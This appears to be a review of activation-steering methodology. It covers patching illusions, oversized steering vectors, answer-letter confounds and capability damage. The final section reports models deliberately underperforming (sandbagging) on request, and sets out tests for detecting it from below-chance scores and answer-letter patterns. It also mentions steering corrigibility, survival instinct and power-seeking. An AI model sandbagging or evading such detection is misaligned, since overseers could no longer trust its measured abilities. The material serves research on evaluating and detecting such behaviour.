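Lengthening the vector does not solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain a component that is present whatever the prompt, and the autoencoder's constants offset it. CAA subtracts one activation from another, so this shared component cancels, and scaling up the result can't restore it. The autoencoder also can't assign negative weights, which the steering vector needs for features that are stronger on the examples without the behaviour. These made up 51.2% of the features active on the contrast prompts. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the two sets of activations through the autoencoder separately and subtracting the weights afterwards.

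This result concerns the vector v alone. A steered activation, h + αv, still contains the shared component, so it can be within the normal range even when v is not.

### Patches that work through an unused direction

An intervention can also produce exactly the expected output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but insert activations from another. A patch can be limited to a single direction v of length 1:

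h' = h + (p₂ − p₁)v

Here p₁ is the activation's original value along v, and p₂ is its value along v on the other input. The patch changes the activation only along v.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Suppose we run it on the input 1 and patch from a run on the input 5.

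1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the first input and (5, 0, 5) for the second.
2. We patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two hidden values.
3. The patch adds 2 to each of those values, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch makes the network behave exactly as if its input had been 5, but in normal operation this direction can't carry the input to the output. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. The patch used the variation in the first to switch on the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

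However, a patch can create an unnatural activation without being misleading. Patching only the third hidden value gives (1, 0, 5). The network never produces this either, since its first and third values are always equal. But the output of 5 now comes through the third value, which normally carries the network's input to its output, and the mismatch with the first value is harmless.

The same thing can happen in a real model. When GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, it predicts "Mary", the name mentioned only once. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed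 alignment search, an optimisation method, to find a direction in this MLP along which a patch would make the model choose the wrong name. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
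|---|---|---|
| The direction found by optimisation | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. The "disconnected part" of an MLP direction is the part that lies in those dimensions. For a residual-stream direction, it is the part that the three main name-choosing heads can't read. Removing the disconnected part from the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though patching that part alone had no effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation, which transfers everything the layer computed about the other sentence, made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both tests.

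Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the trained MLP is no evidence that it has. The mechanism may also explain why editing the weights of a single layer can change a fact even when that layer doesn't appear to store it. The team approximated these edits with interventions along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the interventions' success fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success.

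### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which their group developed. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that the next step of the computation ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, and removing that part will weaken the patch.

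They support this with the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of the third hidden value's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine fails the test. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the shorter vector to that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote and expect it to make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss.

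The toy network can't show whether the test is any good, because the misleading direction leaves a remainder along the same line and would also give 5. The network has a single output number, so only one direction matters, and every patch that passes the test works through that direction. In GPT-2, the remainder can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space, so the test can distinguish between directions.

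Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer.

Both sides accept that patching along a direction like this can change the output. Wu and colleagues would call a well-supported example a discovery about the network's latent structure, and it may be one. For claims about normal operation, it matters more that patching the whole MLP did not move the model towards the wrong name. This could also happen if two parts of the MLP carried the signal and cancelled each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find that implausible because their results suggest the same cancellation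 would have to occur in every MLP between two communicating components.

### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

A patch along one direction can only insert a value that the model produced on another input, whereas the steering coefficient α can be any number. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether effective steering vectors recreate activations that the model produces naturally.

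They began with a task where they could verify that a model used an edited value. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to apply a list of moves to a state and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation without changing the written text, then used the known rules to calculate which hidden bit the next move should produce from the edited state. The model gave that answer in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, against about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. Its answer also changed accordingly when they changed the next move, so the model was applying the rules to the edited value.

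They then steered models with function vectors, which are built from the averaged outputs of a few attention heads that matter for a task. In the state task, a function vector produced the target answer in 64.3% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% for the edit under the same rules. But the function vector changed the activation 2.19 times as much as the edit did, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the edit used.

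The main comparison used two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and a shuffled version matched the same answers to the wrong questions. The goal of steering was to move the model towards the right answer on the shuffled prompt. As a reference, the team replaced the final token's activation with the one from the unshuffled prompt, at the steering layer and every later layer, and defined the resulting gain as 1.

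If steering recreates a natural activation, inserting the real one at the steering layer should work. It had almost no effect, scoring 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. The steering vector should also work at the size of the natural change between the two prompts. At that size it scored 0.007 and 0.017. The effective vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama, which were 77 and 26 times the median natural change. (These ratios are not η, which would use the length of the residual stream instead.)

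The team also tried other directions at the effective vector's length.

| Direction added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The natural change for that prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| The average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| A steering vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| A random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, so a large push alone was not enough. In Qwen, three other structured directions worked at least as well, including one built for a different task. The intervals around these Qwen scores overlap heavily, so their order means little, but the scores give no reason to think that the tense vector carries anything specific to tense. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, which they chose because steering worked there, so the comparison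 doesn't establish a general difference between the models.

The natural activation may also have failed because the team replaced the activation only at the final token. The earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt and could still affect later layers. The model may spread its representation of the task over several tokens or layers. The results show that steering does not restore the final token's natural activation at that layer, but the model could still have a natural representation of the task somewhere else.

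### Subtracting the vector again

Even a large steering vector might work through the model's normal processing. Early layers could convert it into a representation of the task, which the rest of the model would then use. To test this, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving everything the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had created a lasting representation of the task, the steering effect should have remained after the subtraction.

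Across 14 steering directions, subtracting the vector early always removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction was delayed until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, and by then the comparison directions were affecting the answer too. There was no sign that the vector quickly became a self-sustaining representation.

This evidence is less decisive because the subtraction is itself a large intervention. If the intermediate layers had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the activation too far in the opposite direction.

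### Does steering move a meaning or an answer letter?

Even a steering vector of normal size can change the model's answer for the wrong reason. Researchers often score steering with multiple-choice questions, where a vector could make the model more likely to answer "C" regardless of what option C says.

Shih and colleagues tested whether the steering vectors favoured the correct answer by having the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels, then swapping which label stood for the correct answer. A vector that favours the correct answer should push towards the other label after the swap. Half the difference between the pushes under the two assignments gives the part that follows the meaning, and half their sum gives the part that stays with a label. The meaning part was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so steering pushed the models away from the correct answer on average. The label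 part was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. The vectors were therefore not a general signal for the correct answer. However, a vector that helps a model write Spanish words need not help it pick a label, so this test is stricter than the original claim requires.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* examines the problem in more detail for CAA, using NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. The team built steering vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. Once A stands for expected, the original "expected" vector should make the model favour A if it encodes the meaning, or C if it encodes the letter.

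The table gives the average effect across four models, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. Effects are differences in log-likelihood.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
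| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The original test can't distinguish between the two explanations because the letter and the intended meaning point to the same answer. After every reassignment, the push towards the letter was larger than the push towards the intended meaning. In the second and third rows, where every letter has a new meaning, the push towards the intended meaning was negative. The positive values in later rows are weaker evidence for the meaning explanation than they appear, because one letter in each of those rows keeps its original meaning.

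Further tests varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The effect followed the label's place in its series more than its row on the page, so a vector towards C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly. In these tests, Qwen followed the meaning more than the label, by 0.65, while the other three models followed the label.

The letter effect probably arose because the team recorded the activations just before the answer, when the model had already read the options and could prepare to write a particular letter. When they recorded them at the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the effect fell by 98.3%. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length kept 96.3% of the letter effect, and the remainder kept 1.0%. Removing this component didn't reveal a stronger effect of meaning.

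These results don't apply to every CAA vector. The NormBank vectors came from questions in which C always stood for "expected", so letter and meaning were perfectly correlated. The usual CAA recipe assigns the letters at random for each pair, which should average out any preference for a letter. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, steering by contrast followed the meaning under all five reassignments. Those tests used middle layers, while the preference for letters on NormBank appeared mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the difference.

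### Checks for a steering result

A dose-response curve shows how the behaviour changes with α. Researchers should measure it at negative, zero and positive strengths, including several values close to the size of natural changes. The curve's shape alone is not very informative. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict an S-shaped rise in the target concept and mostly found one, except where the output became mostly punctuation. The point where the rise begins is more informative. If it begins at about the size of a natural change, the model may be responding as it normally would, but a result that appears only at 26 or 77 times that size needs other support.

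The curve should also extend far enough to show where steering breaks down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest searching only strengths below the point where a few tokens take most of the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. Researchers can test whether the output still depends on the prompt by steering on unrelated prompts and checking whether the next-token probabilities become nearly identical. General ability may decline at strengths well below that point.

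To compare steering with natural changes, researchers record activations on matched prompts at the layer and token where they will steer. Suppose honest answers have values between −2 and 4 along v, and deceptive ones between 3 and 9. Steering an honest answer from 1 to 8 stays within the range for deception, while steering it to 41 does not. Even when the value along v is normal, the rest of the activation can still be abnormal. In the copying network, the misleading patch gave the activation the same value along v that an input of 5 would have produced, but it changed the second hidden value to 2, when it is normally always 0. Researchers therefore also need to check the rest of the activation, for instance by comparing its distance from the nearest natural activations with the usual distances between natural activations.

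Swapping answer labels requires no more access to activations than steering does. Researchers can randomise the answer letters when they build the vector, reassign them in the test, and separately score the push towards the letter and the push towards the meaning. They should first confirm that the unsteered model can follow the new assignment. Llama followed it on only 70.3% of the pairs in Shih and colleagues' label test, although excluding the pairs it got wrong made the score for meaning more negative.

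Even after relabelling, the model is still choosing from a list, and a vector can have a different effect when the model writes freely. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* applied published CAA vectors to two Llama 2 chat models and had three language models grade the open-ended answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but did not detectably increase refusals in the open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the open-ended answers more sycophantic.

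## Steering that damages the model's abilities

Steering can weaken a model's general abilities well before its output turns into repeated words or punctuation. The model still answers in grammatical sentences, but it makes more mistakes, gives answers that don't fit the prompt, or chooses between options almost at random. Researchers who measure only the target behaviour may mistake these failures for a change in that behaviour.

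### How damage moves a two-option score

Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer to 80% of two-option questions. Researchers then steer it, and the intervention does so much damage that the model guesses on some of the questions. If B is the original score and b is the fraction of answers that become guesses, the new score is

B' = (1 − b)B + 0.5b

For B = 0.8 and b = 0.6, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.62. Sycophancy seems to have fallen by 18 percentage points, although the model is as sycophantic as before whenever it doesn't guess. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides makes the pattern clearer:

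B' − 0.5 = (1 − b)(B − 0.5)

Damage moves a model's sycophancy score toward 0.5. For example, damage that cuts the distance from 0.5 by 60% lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.62 and raises a score of 0.2 to 0.38. The same loss of ability therefore looks like less sycophancy in a model that starts above 0.5 and more in one that starts below it, and it doesn't change a score that starts at 0.5.

A damaged model may also ignore the options and always answer "A". Its score is then 0.5 if A is the sycophantic answer to half the questions, but 0.7 if A is the sycophantic answer to 70% of them. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, give a general formula for a model whose choice of letter doesn't depend on the correct answer:

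expected accuracy = p_A q_A + p_B q_B + …

Here p_A is the fraction of questions whose correct answer is A, and q_A is the fraction on which the model chooses A. The q values sum to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the p values and lies between the smallest and the largest. The formula also works for sycophancy, with "sycophantic" in place of "correct". If researchers spread the sycophantic answers evenly over the letters, damage of this kind pulls the score towards the same value whichever letters the model prefers.

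Many steering studies, including *How Far Can You Steer?*, compare probabilities instead of counting answers. They divide the probability of the letter for the option that shows the behaviour by the combined probability of both letters. Damage that makes the model less certain pulls this score towards 0.5 too, but worse damage can leave it unchanged. If the two probabilities fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.008 and 0.002, the score is still 0.8, although the model would now almost always write something other than either letter. Studies could reveal this damage by also reporting the combined probability, which falls from 1 to 0.01 in this example.

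### Adding and subtracting the same vector

A vector that represents a behaviour should raise the score when researchers add it and lower the score when they subtract it. Damage moves the score towards chance in both cases. Let D₊ be the change in score from adding the vector and D₋ the change from subtracting it. The two effects separate as follows:

opposite part = (D₊ − D₋) / 2

shared part = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

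Suppose the score starts at 0.8, and the vector would move it by 0.1 in either direction in an undamaged model. Steering in either direction also turns 20% of the answers into guesses, which score 0.5 on average. Adding the vector then gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and subtracting it gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The changes are +0.02 and −0.14. Half their difference is the opposite part, 0.08, and their average is the shared part, −0.06. Researchers who only added the vector would conclude that it hardly works, and those who only subtracted it would overestimate its effect.

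The original CAA results on Llama 2 13B Chat show both patterns. For corrigibility, the opposite part is 0.19 and the shared part is 0.07. The unsteered score was already above 0.5, so the positive shared part moves it further from chance, which damage can't explain. The sycophancy score started at 0.63 and fell slightly under both signs. Its opposite part is only 0.02 and its shared part is −0.05, as we would expect from damage. But the model would have to guess on about 38% of the questions to lower the score by 0.05, and a general knowledge test should easily detect so much guessing. The sycophancy result is a reason to run such a test, but doesn't establish damage by itself.

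A short calculation shows why the sign matters. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a linear approximation to explain why steering affects things other than its target. If f is any quantity that a later layer computes from the activation h, then

f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ α(g·v)

where g measures how sensitive f is to changes in each direction. Steering along v therefore changes every quantity whose g is not at right angles to v. A more accurate approximation adds a term ½α²c, where c measures how sharply f curves along v. The first term changes sign with α and the second doesn't. Doubling α doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so a shared effect that is barely measurable at a small strength can dominate at a large one.

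The opposite-sign test can still mislead. A score that starts at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 but can fall much further, which produces a negative shared part without any damage. The two signs may also do different amounts of damage, and some of that difference is then counted in the opposite part. Researchers therefore also need to measure the model's abilities directly.

### Setting a limit on capability loss

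*How Far Can You Steer?* sets a limit on capability loss first, then looks for the strongest steering effect within it. The study covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 series. It steers seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. The procedure for each behaviour has five steps:

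1. Build CAA vectors from one part of the data, and use a second part to choose the layer where steering has the largest effect in both directions combined.
2. At that layer, try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Measure accuracy at each strength on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense continuations of a text).
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each benchmark. Reject the strength if the lower end of any interval shows a loss greater than the budget, which is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
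4. Among the remaining strengths, choose the one with the largest behavioural effect in the desired direction, or leave the model unsteered if none helps.
5. Freeze these settings and test behaviour and abilities on new questions.

Using the lower end of the interval means that a steering vector passes only if the data make a large loss unlikely, not merely if the study failed to find one.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations for each limit on capability loss. With a limit of 1 point, the procedure left the model unsteered in 32 combinations and steered it in 24. The behavioural effect held up on new questions in 23 of those 24, but capability loss stayed within the limit in only 9, so 9 of 24 (37.5%) passed both tests. With a limit of 3 points, the procedure steered the model in 55 combinations. The behavioural effect held up in 48, capability loss stayed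 within the limit in 44, and 40 (72.7%) passed both tests. With a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 (76.8%) passed both.

The behavioural effects were stable, averaging 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new questions. Almost every setting under the tightest budget would have passed a check that held out only behavioural data. The vectors had much larger effects than control directions matched for size or for disruption of unrelated prompts, so general damage doesn't explain the average gain.

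The low pass rate at 1 point probably overstates the damage. Suppose steering corrects 45 of 1,500 benchmark answers and makes another 45 wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval is still more than 1 point below zero, so this harmless intervention fails. The study notes that its 1-point results may partly reflect this uncertainty. Selection makes the problem worse, because some steering strengths pass the first capability test by luck and then fail on new questions.

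Llama 3.1 often came closest to breaking the limit on MMLU, while the other three models often came closest on HellaSwag. A study that set a limit for only one of these benchmarks could have missed the largest loss.

### Abilities outside the protected benchmarks

A steered model can pass three benchmarks and still lose other abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* also tested its 3-point settings on two tasks that weren't used to choose them. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.63% on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and this rise means the model gave the actual next token roughly 6% less probability. Perplexity tended to rise more when η, the size of the added vector relative to the residual stream, was larger (rank correlation 0.819).

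On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points across 56 conditions. The confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero in only 14 conditions and included zero in the other 42. With just 64 questions, the interval would include zero even if steering spoiled ten correct answers and fixed four wrong ones, a fall of 9.4 points. The average is more convincing than any single condition, but the 56 results are not independent confirmations because they all used the same 64 questions.

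A maths problem may also be more vulnerable than a multiple-choice question because the model has to write out several steps while being steered. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a ten-step solution succeeds about 82% of the time. At 96% per step, this falls to 66%. A loss of 2 points per step, which would fit within a 3-point budget, becomes a loss of 15 points over the whole solution.

### Damage in open-ended answers

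Open-ended answers have no chance level, so damage can raise or lower a score depending on what is being graded. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested its 3-point settings on 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which came from steered models. The table applies the opposite-sign calculation to the averages across all four models.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Opposite part | Shared part |
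|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Adding the sycophancy vector raised sycophancy and subtracting it lowered it. The part of the effect that reversed with the sign was about three times as large as the part that stayed the same. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the score by about 0.22, so a test that only added the vector would have seemed to succeed. Damage to the model would explain this result, since a model that has more trouble recalling facts will invent more of them.

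On 150 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, hallucination steering with the same vectors did move the score in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions. As with the Llama 2 refusal vector, success on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to open-ended answers. The open-ended changes were small, though, and the study didn't check its grader against human judgements.

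The grading also left out some of the most damaged answers. In 12 of 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer failed to end within 4,096 tokens, and the study removed the whole set. All 12 came from Llama 3.1. Seven occurred when the study subtracted the refusal vector and five when it added the hallucination vector, or 29% and 21% of the prompts in those conditions. Removing whole sets keeps the comparison fair for the remaining prompts, but the averages then exclude the prompts on which steering caused this failure. A paper should therefore report the number of unfinished answers alongside the score.

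### Scores that include fluency and relevance

Some evaluations build damage into the steering score. In AXBENCH, the comparison of steering methods on 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). They combined the grades using the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

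The score is zero if any grade is zero. An answer that repeats the target word in clumsy sentences and doesn't address the question might get C = 2, I = 0 and F = 1. The ordinary average of these grades is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. A relevant, fluent answer that only partly expresses the concept (C = 1, I = 2, F = 2) scores 1.5.

The separate grades are also worth reporting, because a combined score of zero can mean either that steering did nothing (C = 0) or that the model's answer didn't address the question (I = 0). With every steering method in AXBENCH, the relevance grade fell steadily as steering became stronger. In the earlier layers, the concept grade rose at first and then fell.

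Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar pattern for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As steering became stronger, most behaviours increased and then declined, while the answers kept getting less coherent and less relevant. On a scale from 0 to 100, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were prompted instead. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

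Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points relative to prompting, and Bas and Novak conclude that such failures are easy to bring out of the model. But the steered answers were also half as relevant and coherent as usual, so they could contain more false statements just because the model is damaged. The strength experiments used only positive values, from 1 to 20, so they don't show whether subtracting the vector would have reduced hallucination or also increased it.

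A fluency grade also misses damage that leaves the writing intact, so a fluent, relevant answer with the wrong facts can get full marks in AXBENCH. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds tests of knowledge, maths, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It compares 23 methods on two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method without also causing more side effects on average. One of the strongest steering methods raised the concept grade by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven measures scaled to a common range. The average alone doesn't show whether the loss was small on every measure or, for example, 0.66 on two of them and zero on the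 rest.

The measured damage can also depend on the language of the test. In the smaller Gemma model, difference-in-means vectors raised the concept grade by about 0.31 both in English and in four other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others, so testing only in English would have revealed less than half of the damage.

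Steering can also raise scores on abilities it isn't meant to affect, as Yang and colleagues found with some weak interventions. When they reversed the vector, the gains disappeared or became losses, which suggests that the direction affects several concepts at once. For example, a vector that makes a model more careful could also improve its maths. Such a vector isn't specific to its target, but its side effects aren't general damage.

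### Attention rerouting

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace some of the damage from steering to changes in attention. They studied query-space steering, which alters only the vectors that attention heads use to decide where to look. For each token, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k from every token it can attend to. The score for token j is

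s_j = q·k_j / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The head gives each token a share of attention proportional to exp(s_j). Query-space steering replaces q with q + λr, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength, so the score for token j changes by λ(r·k_j)/√d. Dividing the new share of token i by the new share of token j gives

a'_i / a'_j = (a_i / a_j) × exp(λ r·(k_i − k_j) / √d)

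Only the difference between the two keys remains. If r has the same dot product with every key, all the scores change by the same amount and attention stays the same. Otherwise, attention moves between tokens. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the price in a maths problem and 20% to another token, a ratio of 4 to 1. If steering raises the other token's score by 2 relative to the price's, the ratio falls to 4 × exp(−2), or about 0.54, and the price gets 35% of the attention.

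An attention head usually concentrates on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens, though tokens chosen by their share of attention can include attention sinks. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the rest of the prompt, more so as λ increased. In one example, the steered model responded that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

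One remedy is to remove the parts of the steering vector r that affect attention. Luo and colleagues removed the directions along which keys vary most. The model's other abilities recovered, but removing directions that covered just 20% of the variation in the keys largely ended the steering effect on TruthfulQA. The formula implies that query-space steering has to change attention somewhere to work, and the experiment shows that it relied heavily on these directions. Rerouting attention is therefore part of how this kind of steering works, as well as a cause of the damage.

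The paper's method, SKOP, removes only the parts of r that shift attention between focus tokens and other tokens, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, with grades from 1 to 4 in the first two rows and percentages in the others.

| Test | Unsteered | CAA | Query steering | Query steering with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
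| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

With CAA, accuracy on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These losses are much larger than those in *How Far Can You Steer?* because Luo and colleagues steered at every layer and chose the strength with the greatest behavioural effect, without a limit on capability loss.

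SKOP restored most of the lost ability but barely changed the corrigibility grade. If damage had produced the corrigibility effect, repairing the damage should have weakened the effect. A separate test on the high-risk heads also points away from damage as the cause, because the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced most of the steering effect, while the part it removes caused most of the damage. Repairing the damage and measuring the behaviour again is therefore a useful check when researchers know how the damage arises.

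Damage to attention can also weaken the steering itself. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it retrieved a fact from a long text. At 16,000 tokens, query steering reduced retrieval accuracy from 97.8% to 72.6%, and only 36.4% of the answers had the right format. With SKOP, accuracy was 88.2%, and 71.6% of the answers had the right format.

The result concerns query-space steering, where the vector can act only through attention. CAA changes the residual stream, which affects queries, keys, values and the input to each MLP. Rerouting may explain some of CAA's damage too, but Luo and colleagues leave that for future work.

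### When the target behaviour is poor performance

Capability loss is hardest to rule out when the behaviour being studied lowers the model's score, as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) does. If researchers add a "sandbagging vector" and accuracy falls from 90% to 25%, they may have made the model withhold correct answers it could give, or made it unable to give them. A capability budget doesn't help, because it would rule out the behaviour they are trying to produce.

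*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test from clinical psychology, where patients sometimes exaggerate memory problems. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers will score around chance. Someone who scores well below chance must know many of the right answers in order to avoid them. The formula from Gan and colleagues shows that a model that chooses letters independently of the correct answer can't have an expected accuracy below the smallest p, where p is the share of correct answers under a given letter. If each letter has 25% of the correct answers, an expected accuracy below 25% shows that the model is using the correct answers to avoid them. An actual score can fall a little lower by luck, so a score on 100 questions should be below about 16% before it is convincing.

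Some models score below chance when asked to underperform. Gan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoning questions with four options, asking Claude to perform at 20% of its ability and Gemini at 30%. Both scored 1.2%, far below the 25% that a model without the ability would get on average by guessing. Without such a request, they scored about 97%.

The floor assumes that every answer is a valid letter. If a fraction u of the answers are unusable and count as wrong, the floor is multiplied by (1 − u). With u = 0.4 and four equally common letters, it falls from 25% to 15%. Steering can plausibly make answers unusable. One attention-steering method that Luo and colleagues tested reduced ARC-Challenge accuracy to 15.8%, although none of its vectors targeted underperformance. Researchers should count unusable answers separately before they treat a score below the floor as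 evidence of sandbagging.

A score at chance doesn't prove inability either. When told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%. A model that answers this way scores near chance even if it could have answered correctly.

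The distribution of answers across letters can therefore reveal underperformance that isn't visible in the score. Gan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to imitate a weaker one, and could adjust how strongly the training affected its answers. Near the bottom of the range, up to 97% of its new errors fell on the letter D, whereas no letter received more than 27% of the weaker model's errors. When the team moved the options to different letters at a less extreme setting, the model still chose D for 66.5% of the questions, so it was choosing by letter rather than content.

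The models can also be compared by the difficulty of the questions they missed. At the same overall accuracy, the weaker model solved 15% of the hardest third of the questions, while the steered model solved 41% and missed more of the easy ones. Reading the mistakes was less useful, because when two people sorted 740 transcripts by type of error, the mix on the reasoning questions was the same for both models.

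In a steered model, these signs show that it fails differently from a naturally weaker one, but they don't show that it is sandbagging, because damage could also push every answer towards D or make the model miss easy questions. A model can also underperform deliberately without showing these signs. When Gan and colleagues told a frontier model to answer as a beginner, its accuracy fell to 32%, with errors spread over the options, so it passed both the floor test and the letter test.

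The opposite-sign test can separate the two explanations if the model's starting score is low enough to leave room for improvement. Suppose researchers instruct a model to underperform, and it scores 45% on four-option questions. If a steering vector only damages the model, adding and subtracting it will both pull the score towards 25%. If subtracting it raises the score to 80%, damage can't be the cause, and the model must have kept most of the ability it appeared to lack. The vector might still represent obedience to the instruction rather than underperformance itself.

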